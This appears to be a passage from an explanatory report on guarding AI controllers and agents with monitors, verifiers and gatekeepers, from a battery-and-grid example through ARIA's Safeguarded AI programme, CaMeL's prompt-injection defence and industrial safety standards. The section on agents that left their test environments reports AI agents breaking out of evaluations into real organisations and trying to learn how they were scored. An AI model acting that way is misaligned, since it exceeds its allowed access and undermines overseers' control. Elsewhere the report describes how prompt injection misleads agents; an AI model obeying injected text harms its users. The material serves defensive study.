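In operation, the verifier has to approve every output before it affects the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trusted backup that takes over if the monitor finds any, much as in Simplex. The operator can also approve the AI for a limited period, since there is less to prove about a shorter period. When the period ends, the AI shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

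They don't specify how to keep the AI behind the verifier, and say their approach is compatible with any containment method. In wrapper terms, they specify the adapter but not the encapsulation, so whoever builds a gatekeeper still has to establish that the AI can't bypass it.

### The case for provable containment

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Their argument starts from the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Finding a proof can be extremely hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A checker for Metamath, a formal system that covers mainstream mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the proof's length.

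People can let an AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, as long as it does not write the proof checker. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false. The AI and the checker divide the work as a learned controller and its fixed monitor do. The checker is small enough to meet Anderson's 1972 requirement that someone can analyse it completely.

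Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware. Chips would run only programs that carry a valid proof, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check a formal condition before acting. Hardware would also enforce rules for changing those conditions, which would protect the configuration path. They apply the idea to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in which a terrorist group wants to use AI to release a deadly virus. The group would need design software, computing power, a synthesis machine and drones, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a check on any one of them could stop the attack.

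Those checks work in series, which favours the defender. But the group can choose among all the synthesis machines in the world, and any machine without a check gives it a way to bypass the safeguard. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards that every maker of powerful hardware would have to follow, though mathematics cannot ensure that they all comply.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no alternative to proving safety, using Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states. If a safety property of a computer has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that way. This is convincing for a formal description of a machine, whose states one could in principle list. It does not follow that anyone can find the proof,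 or that the description matches the machine. A system can also be safe without anyone having proved it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then be relying on evidence, which a hostile AI could manipulate.

### Whether the world model can be good enough

Critics' most direct objection is that a proof about a model establishes little about the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within them; no plausible revision of physics would change how a transformer heats up, for example.

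Facts that physics alone cannot settle are a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on details of human cells that somebody has to measure.

They reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

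(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one decision a minute and an ε of one in a million, the battery would stay safe for a whole day with a probability of at least 99.86 per cent. If ε were one in 10,000, that figure would fall to 87 per cent. But people have to estimate ε from experience, which is a poor guide to the unprecedented situations that Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create.

They also reply that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This argument is probably weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, whereas the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI's neural network, where nobody could audit it.

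They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts those assumptions in writing, where regulators and outsiders can challenge them. That is a good reason to build world models, but the word "guaranteed" is justified only as far as the assumptions hold.

Engineers would have to learn the model from data where the world is too complex to model by hand. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned model can contain everything it needs to predict rewards and still omit a fact that distinguishes a safe action from an unsafe one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models whose errors engineers can measure, and agents that detect and correct deviations from their specifications as they operate. It presents this as a vision for future research, with early results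 for some parts.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not help if nobody could specify what to avoid. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

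Designers could specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm, instead of harm itself. But the measure may stop correlating with harm once an AI starts optimising against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A gatekeeper may increase this optimisation pressure, since an AI that is rewarded more for outputs that pass will look for outputs the specification failed to rule out.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system. For example, engineers can require that a car not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one correctly. Designers can also use conditions that are stricter than necessary, or begin with tasks that are easy to specify, such as preventing anyone from logging into a computer without the right credentials. Other AI systems could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different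 results.

These suggestions work best where harm has a physical measure, such as a temperature or a collision. For a general assistant, Dalrymple and colleagues mainly reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. The comparison is fair, but a gatekeeper is meant to provide a stronger guarantee than most other approaches, so a wrong specification undermines it more.

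### Text as a path

An AI that can only print text still affects the world through the people who read it. For example, a technician might turn up the battery's power at the local panel because the AI recommended it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI will be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail.

The world model therefore has to include the readers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They propose listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This range is hard to choose. If it includes the technician setting P to 1, the verifier can't approve the recommendation or almost any other message, but if it leaves that out, a persuasive message might still lead the technician to do it.

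Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware checks avoid the need to predict what the reader will do. If the battery's monitor also covered the local panel, the technician could not overheat the transformer from there, whatever advice appeared on the screen. This protects against harm that requires a particular machine, but would not prevent harm that people can do with a phone call or a bank transfer.

Another option is to restrict what the AI can output. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a mathematical AI that interacts only with a proof checker and can only add proven statements to a library. Such an AI would have little opportunity to persuade anyone, but it could not do most of the work people want from a general assistant.

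### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple took the proposal into government research as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme ARIA backs with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

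Power grids were a leading example. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) described how engineers would turn rules such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI would then produce a specialised grid application and a proof that it obeyed them. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the application. Operators would keep checking that the grid matched the model, because the guarantee would hold only while it did. Dalrymple noted that balancing supply and demand costs Britain's National Grid over £3 billion a year, partly because operators cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout and so keep large margins.

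The programme funded one project close to the battery example. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) introduced SAGEflex, which studied learned controllers for electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. Each device would make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. The researchers said the industry had not adopted such controllers because they lacked safety guarantees, and set out to develop safety specifications, test problems and a software platform. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* lists the project's dates as February 2025 to May 2026.

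In April 2026 the project's leader, Thomas Morstyn, co-authored a paper on a related method. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a separate neural network for each device, using a power-flow model to account for the physics of the local electricity network. Once trained, each device acts on its own measurements without communicating. Training of this kind does not by itself block a bad command later, so a separate gatekeeper would have to do that.

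By then ARIA had cancelled its plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for its gatekeeper, and had moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

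ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, although existing projects could finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than open access to general models, but that progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Once a powerful model is openly available, anyone with a copy can run it without a gatekeeper.

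Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their aims include containing AI agents. ARIA planned eight-week rounds of work in its call for proposals, with a separate team attacking each verified system.

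Energy balancing is still a possible application. For automated control, Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified, as in the Simplex design. The grid might benefit sooner from a formally verified firewall, which was Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in late 2025. It would protect connections between grid sites, water systems and other infrastructure that once ran on dedicated wires and now use the internet. It would also address one weakness of the gateways that protect old devices, because those gateways run general network software that nobody has fully verified.

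That narrower goal has a precedent in a programme run by the US agency DARPA, where formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. No comparable demonstration exists for a gatekeeper around a general AI system. ARIA turned away from such a gatekeeper because of the pace of AI progress and the politics, so its decision is not evidence that the design would fail.

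### Checking an agent's tool calls

A more modest kind of gatekeeper already works for AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next. The model produces only text. To send an email or read a file, it writes a request, known as a *tool call*, that ordinary software carries out. That software can check each call against a fixed policy before carrying it out. In the battery example, the policy could reject any call that sets P above 0.81.

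A limit on a single call does not identify whose instructions led to it. Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, who can include text that the model treats as instructions, an attack called *prompt injection*. Developers can train models to resist it, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that training gives no formal guarantee and that attackers can adapt.

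CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses the problem outside the model. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose the battery's owner asks an agent to send the transformer's temperature log to the engineer named in this morning's maintenance email. CaMeL would proceed as follows:

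1. The planning model receives the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the engineer's address, fetches the log and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label, called a *capability*, that records where it came from and who may read it. The log has a label too.
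5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the labels against a fixed policy. If the policy lets only the company's staff read the log and the address belongs to somebody else, it blocks the call.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email, but it could still make the second model return the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that Willison's division alone protects the sequence of actions but not the data that pass through it. The labels add protection for the data.

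Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contain planted instructions. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injection attacks in this test.

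Some of CaMeL's limitations follow from its design. If the owner asks the agent to do whatever the maintenance email requests, the planning model would have to read the email to write the program, and CaMeL prevents that. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will limit agents less as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL also trusts the owner's request and whoever wrote the policy. It does not protect against false text meant for a person. A planted email could make the second model report that the transformer is cool when it is hot. The interpreter would show this report to the owner, who is allowed to read it, and the owner might then raise the power.

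### Successors and grid agents

Two papers from late 2026 extend the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents that pass work to each other. In one example, an agent that queries a database reports to an agent that coordinates the task. A malicious instruction in the database could spread from the first to the second. Because each agent receives the instruction as the output of a tool, CaMeL treats it as untrusted both times, and the instruction cannot change what either agent does next.

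*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, the language that designers of shields use for rules about sequences of events. Such a rule might forbid an agent to contact anyone outside the company after it opens a confidential file. CaMeL's policy applies when the agent makes a call, but its plan is a program, so software can also check the plan before it runs. *CaMeLoT* also covers *liveness*, which a monitor that only blocks actions cannot ensure. Liveness requires that something eventually happens, such as a technician's switch being restored after a test.

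Labels record where data came from but not what an action will do. They therefore need a second check on the action's effects, as does authentication on an old grid device.

That second check matters because researchers are building language-model agents for power grids. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety gates for such agents on local grids with many solar panels and batteries, cites several examples, including GridMind for analysis and operations and Grid-Agent for control. It also cites TwinGridShield, a 2026 design by M. F. Rafy that considers an action's consequences when deciding whether to authorise it. Such a check needs a model of the grid, so the questions about world models apply here too, though a grid is much easier to model than the whole world.

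### What a shell and a network add

Many agents have far more general tools than "send this file" or "set P". Programmers often give them a network connection and a *shell*, a text interface for running any program on a computer. These tools make an agent much more useful, but also much harder to wrap.

If a battery accepts power levels in steps of 0.01, its controller has 101 possible commands, while a shell accepts about 4 × 10³⁹ different lines of 20 characters, although most of them do nothing. A simple interval can cover even infinitely many values of P because similar power levels have similar effects. In a shell, changing one character can turn a harmless command into a destructive one, and the same command can do different things depending on the files it uses. An agent can also write a new program and run it, in which case the monitor would have to work out what that program does.

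A shell command may also reveal as little about its purpose as the operating system calls that Meeson and colleagues studied in 1997.

Through a shell, the agent may also reach stored passwords, other running programs and perhaps the monitor's own settings, so one tool can open several of the kinds of unwrapped path that threaten the battery. A network connection adds every service the computer can contact, each with its own functions. Engineers can list and inspect the battery's five paths, but nobody can list every path from a shell on a networked computer. Designers therefore either replace the shell with a few narrow tools or isolate the whole computer and guard its boundary.

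### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, several such boundaries turned out to be open. In July, agents that were supposed to be isolated during an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused part of its training for two weeks. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the case. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations meant to stay within a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

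The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, and that in response OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, also in September.

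Most public information comes from the developers, who decide what to disclose. The Hugging Face case is better supported because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation.

METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, so prompt injection does not explain their behavior. CaMeL separates trusted plans from untrusted text to protect against a different threat, in which an outsider misleads an agent that is working for its user. If the planning model itself produces a harmful plan, only the policy on tool calls can block it, and that policy covers only calls that go through the interpreter.

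Both companies responded by stopping work, which is equivalent to idling the battery. A developer can halt an evaluation or a training run for weeks, but a grid operator that relied on an agent to balance supply and demand would need a fallback controller ready to take over at once.

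## Finding and closing the paths

A fixed installation such as the battery has few enough connections for engineers to try to list every path. They can work in four steps:

1. List everything that can change the equipment or the monitor.
2. Trace each item back to whoever or whatever can use it.
3. Mark every place where a monitor stands.
4. Find the smallest set of points that cuts every route.

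Working backwards from the damage is safer than working forwards from the controller, because the controller may have nothing to do with the damage. For example, the battery's transformer overheats when too much current flows through it. That current comes from the inverter, through a cable with a circuit breaker. Engineers ask what can change the inverter's output, then what can change each of those things, until they reach a person, a program or a physical fault.

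| Path | What it can change | Who or what can use it | Monitor on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point line | The inverter's power | The learned controller, or anyone who can log in to its computer | Yes |
| Remote connection | The inverter's power | The vendor's engineers, or anyone with their password | No |
| Local panel | The inverter's power | Anyone on site who can reach it | No |
| Temperature sensor line | The monitor's decisions | A faulty sensor, or anyone who can reach the cable | No |
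| Configuration updates | The inverter's settings and the monitor's limit | Anyone who can supply or install an update | No |

Tracing the paths back can show that two of them start in the same place. For example, if the vendor sends updates over its remote connection, an attacker who steals one password can use both the update path and the remote access path.

Guarding each path separately would take five checks. But all five can overheat the transformer only by way of the inverter's output, which has to pass through the breaker, so a single check there cuts every route. (Reliability engineers use *cut set* in another sense, for a set of failures that together cause an accident.)

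On a more complicated diagram, engineers can use Menger's theorem from graph theory. The smallest number of points needed to block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no point between their start and end. For the battery, that number is one. If a second battery fed the same transformer through its own breaker, two routes would share no point, and the engineers would need at least two checks. They also have to exclude points where they cannot install a check, such as the inside of the vendor's inverter.

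### A hardwired trip at the breaker

The check at the breaker is a *hardwired trip*, which needs no software. Engineers fix a temperature switch to the transformer and wire it to the breaker. The switch opens at a set temperature, the breaker disconnects the battery, and the transformer cools. This works whether the dangerous command came from the controller, the vendor or the panel, and even if the monitor has received a false temperature or a new limit. It also works in a heatwave, because the switch responds to the actual temperature and does not use the formula.

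Suppose the switch may be off by up to 2 °C in either direction. If engineers set it to 107 °C, it opens between 105 and 109 °C. A transformer at 109 °C and full power warms by about 0.7 °C a minute, so the breaker has more than a minute to open before the temperature reaches 110 °C. But normal operation must now stay below 105 °C to avoid a trip. The monitor's blunt rule therefore tightens from P ≤ 0.81 to P ≤ 0.79. At P = 0.79, the transformer settles at 104.9 °C.

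The trip still depends on several things:

- The switch has to stay in contact with the transformer. If it comes loose, it measures the air.
- The wiring has to fail safely. If the breaker stays closed only while current flows around the loop, a cut wire opens it. But a technician who joins the ends of the loop with a spare piece of wire disables the trip, and everything continues to look normal.
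- The breaker has to open. Its contacts can weld together, and its mechanism can stick.
- The breaker has to stay open until someone has inspected the transformer. If the vendor can close it remotely, the remote connection is again a way round the protection.
- Software must not be able to change the setting. Many modern protective relays are small computers, and one with a network port brings back the configuration path.

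A failed trip may cause no symptoms until the day the transformer overheats, so staff have to test it. If trips fail at a rate of λ per year and staff test every τ years, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The probability that the trip is out of order at a random moment is therefore about

λτ / 2.

If a monitor fails on average once in 100 years and is tested every year, the chance that it is broken when needed is one in 200. With a test every five years, the chance is one in 40.

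The trip protects only against overheating, not against rapid power swings that disturb the grid. It also gives a vandal a new way to disconnect the battery, by warming the switch with a heat gun.

### Other ways to close a path

The breaker is the last common point before the transformer. A check there is hard to bypass, but like a low-level software adapter, it usually has less information. This is a small drawback for a temperature switch, because temperature is what matters for protecting the transformer. But the switch can only disconnect the battery, so the designers still want a monitor on the set-point line to reduce the power before the switch trips the breaker.

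The owner may want to keep the vendor's remote connection for diagnosing faults. A *one-way link*, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If it points outwards, the vendor's engineers can read the inverter's measurements but can't send commands or updates. If a technician brings updates on a memory stick instead, the stick is a new path and belongs in the inventory. A link that points inwards, for example to bring in weather forecasts, stops data from leaking out but doesn't block false forecasts.

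Where a device has to receive commands, the check can refuse any message not on a permitted list, as the strict adapter did with the inverter's undocumented test command. This does not stop harmful uses of permitted commands. Designers also have to choose what happens when no message arrives. If the set-point line fails while the battery is at full power, an inverter that keeps its last setting will overheat the transformer. Dropping to zero after ten seconds without a valid command prevents this.

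Removing unused functions shortens the inventory of paths to monitor. For example, a spare network port filled with glue no longer needs a monitor. But owners cannot remove functions they do not know about, and often they can only switch off the others in the settings, which a later update may reverse.

### Separating the controller and monitor on one computer

Engineers can isolate the monitor from the learned controller by giving the monitor its own hardware or by using a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that divides one computer between several operating systems and keeps them apart. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, from the Sant'Anna school in Pisa, describes two systems that use a hypervisor, one that balances a pendulum and one that drives a rover down a corridor.

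Three of the pendulum processor's four cores ran Linux and the neural network. The fourth ran a small real-time operating system with the monitor, the fallback controller and the code that drives the motor. The Linux cores had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. They received the pendulum's position and speed through one port and returned a command through another, and each port held only the latest message. Every 2 ms the monitor checked whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum and whether a fresh command had arrived.

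The monitor's calculations took less than 4 microseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network, including the network's own calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The control loop repeats every 4 ms, so the slowest round trip met the deadline by about 0.02 ms. The loop produces 10,000 commands in 40 seconds, so longer delays seem likely in service. They should reduce performance rather than safety, because the monitor can switch control to the fallback when a command is late.

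The monitor itself had a gap because it checked only the pendulum's present state, and a full guarantee requires predicting the next one. The researchers left out the prediction because time and computing power were limited, and because a single bad command never put the pendulum beyond recovery in their experiments.

On the rover, both sides ran Linux because the equipment needed Linux drivers, but the researchers removed internet access and unnecessary services from the trusted copy. They assigned each physical port to one side, with the laser scanner and motors on the trusted side and the camera and internet connection on the untrusted one. The sides communicated through two areas of shared memory. In each, one side could only write and the other could only read. This still allowed two-way communication, but every command from the network arrived in one place, where the monitor could check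 it. More than 99 per cent of short messages made the round trip in 10 millionths of a second or less, a negligible delay for a rover that acts ten times a second.

The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and 1 metre per second at closer range. At the closest range, it stopped the rover until an operator restarted it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

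That experiment tested the monitor rather than the isolation. The researchers acknowledge that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack, and they reported no attempt to break through the hypervisor. Three of the seven authors also had ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The result also depended on the wrapped component. The researchers had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that limit, so the single successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at the higher speed.

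If the battery's controller and monitor share a computer, a hypervisor could stop the controller from overwriting the monitor's limit. It would not affect the remote connection, which reaches the inverter without passing through that computer. The hypervisor's settings determine which ports the controller and monitor can use, so the inventory would need to list them as another path. The controller and monitor would also share a chip and a power supply, so one fault could stop both. Separate computers avoid this, though the extra space, weight and power they need matter on a drone and hardly at all beside a grid battery.

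### Industrial standards

Process plants use IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for safety instrumented systems, the kind of system that the Triton attackers targeted. Edition 2.1 of its main part, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2017), includes requirements for preventing one cause from defeating several protections, for the interfaces that maintenance staff use, for periodic tests and for modifications. The set of documents that IEC (2026) published in February still contains that edition.

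Designers usually make a safety system independent by giving it its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, so that a fault in the ordinary control system cannot disable them. The battery's trip follows this pattern, but it would lose its independence if it read the temperature from the monitor's sensor line.

Plants also bypass protections on purpose, for example to test a sensor without stopping production. In good practice, someone authorises each bypass, another measure makes up for the missing protection, and a display shows that the bypass is active until it ends at a fixed time. Suppose a technician has to replace the battery's temperature switch while the battery is running. If the transformer starts at 30 °C, an hour at full power would bring it to 105.9 °C, so a one-hour permit is safe in ordinary weather whatever the controller does. If it starts at 80 °C, it could reach its limit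 in 34 minutes. The plant in the Triton case had a bypass with no end time, because a key switch had been left in the "program" position.

Safety standards cover attackers in less detail. IEC 61511's parent standard, IEC 61508, is under revision, and The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. According to the draft's scope, from IEC, the parent standard sets requirements for deliberate attacks only in hazard and risk analysis. For the rest, it refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series on industrial security. A team that follows only the safety standard could therefore produce a good list of possible faults but a poor list of possible attacks.

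Under IEC 62443, engineers divide an installation into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and control each *conduit*, or link between zones. The battery's remote connection is a conduit and would need its own check. A check at a zone's boundary does not control traffic within the zone, so a zone that is too large offers little protection. The mobile network in the Polish attack, where any device could contact any other, was in effect one very large zone. When an old device cannot meet a requirement, its owner can use a compensating measure, such as the locked cabinet and door sensor around a legacy link.

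Aviation has a standard for wrapped components, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It was written mainly for drones and covers any function that was not developed to normal aviation standards, including learned functions. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026.

An F3269 design resembles Simplex, with a switch that must take instructions only from the monitor and must always pass on the output of exactly one source. The design must also detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The system provides protection only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and some fallback can deal with it, and it may be used only in those conditions. An aircraft may have several such systems as long as they do not compete for the same output. Separate monitors on the battery's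 set-point line and remote connection would compete, since both would set P.

ASTM is less strict about isolation. It recommends separating the parts but does not require it, and its standard does not cover integrating hardware and software. The rules for the switch cover only the switch's output, so engineers would have to find any other cable to the same motor during the aircraft's wider safety assessment.

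### Evidence that nothing bypasses the monitor

The battery's owner also needs evidence from the installation itself. Engineers can get it through *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the protection responds. They can warm the temperature switch with a heater while the transformer is cold, then request a little power through the controller, the remote connection and the panel in turn. The breaker should open and stay open each time. Engineers can also send the monitor a false temperature and try to install an unauthorised update.

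If a protection works in all of n independent tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 successful tests, that limit is about 1 per cent. To support a claim of one failure in a million by testing alone, they would need about three million tests, all successful.

A protection that passes its tests can later become disconnected, as software adapters did after upgrades. Many systems therefore use a *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. In *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino describe a monitor for connected vehicles that checks heartbeats from other components. It declares a component late only after several missed heartbeats in a row, so one lost message does not cause a switch.

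They also propose watching the monitor with a separate circuit on the same board, which observes the electrical traffic between the processor and its memory. The circuit starts a countdown when the processor reaches the first instruction of the monitor's program and stops it at the last. If the countdown reaches zero, the monitor has overrun. The circuit also counts incoming messages, because the monitor's timing is guaranteed only up to a certain number of them. The circuit doesn't slow the monitor or require changes to its code.

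Casimiro and colleagues measured the monitor's speed but not how well the circuit catches faults. With 100 safety rules, the monitor took about 6 ms on a processor built from reconfigurable logic and 0.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The faster version ran without the circuit because the Raspberry Pi could not support it. They also warn that there may be no good response when a monitor fails during a critical task such as landing a space probe. A monitor failure is easier to handle in the battery's case, because the breaker can open.

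A heartbeat shows that the monitor is running, but not that commands pass through it. If someone ran a cable around the battery's monitor, the heartbeat would continue. To check, the owner can send a command that the monitor should refuse. If the limit is 0.79, a test device on the controller's side could send a command for 0.80 for a few seconds each day, which is too short to harm the transformer. If the inverter delivers 0.80, the command has bypassed the monitor.

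The owner also needs a record of outcomes that is independent of the monitor, unlike LabGuard's count of its own violations. For the battery, a power meter at the breaker could record the actual output on a separate computer. If the monitor's log shows that it approved P = 0.5 all afternoon but the meter shows 0.75, something else set the power. This comparison can reveal an unlisted path, but only after someone has used it, and only if the meter doesn't rely on data from the inverter.

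All this evidence goes out of date when the installation changes. The National Academies include documenting every change, including maintenance, in the basic steps of a safety assessment. For a wrapper, each change should also prompt a new inventory. Retraining the controller counts as a change, since the new version may need another network connection.

### Why tests cannot rule out an unlisted path

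Engineers choose which paths to test from their list. If all five of the battery's listed paths pass every test, a sixth could still exist, and more tests of the same five would not reveal it. Safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system, as the National Academies note, but passing a test does not show that the knowledge was complete.

A second inventory, made by people who have not seen the first, can indicate how many paths are still missing. Suppose one team lists 12 paths and another lists 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds. If its 10 paths are also two-thirds of all the paths, there are 15 in total, one more than the 14 the teams found between them. The true number is probably higher, because a path that is hard for one team to find, such as an undocumented function, is usually hard for the other to find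 too.

Engineers can also choose a claim that is easier to check. They can show that the battery's current can reach the transformer only through the breaker by inspecting a few metres of cable, and inspecting it again after any electrical work. Showing that no unlisted path can set P to 1 is harder, because they would have to know about everything that might ever send the inverter a command.
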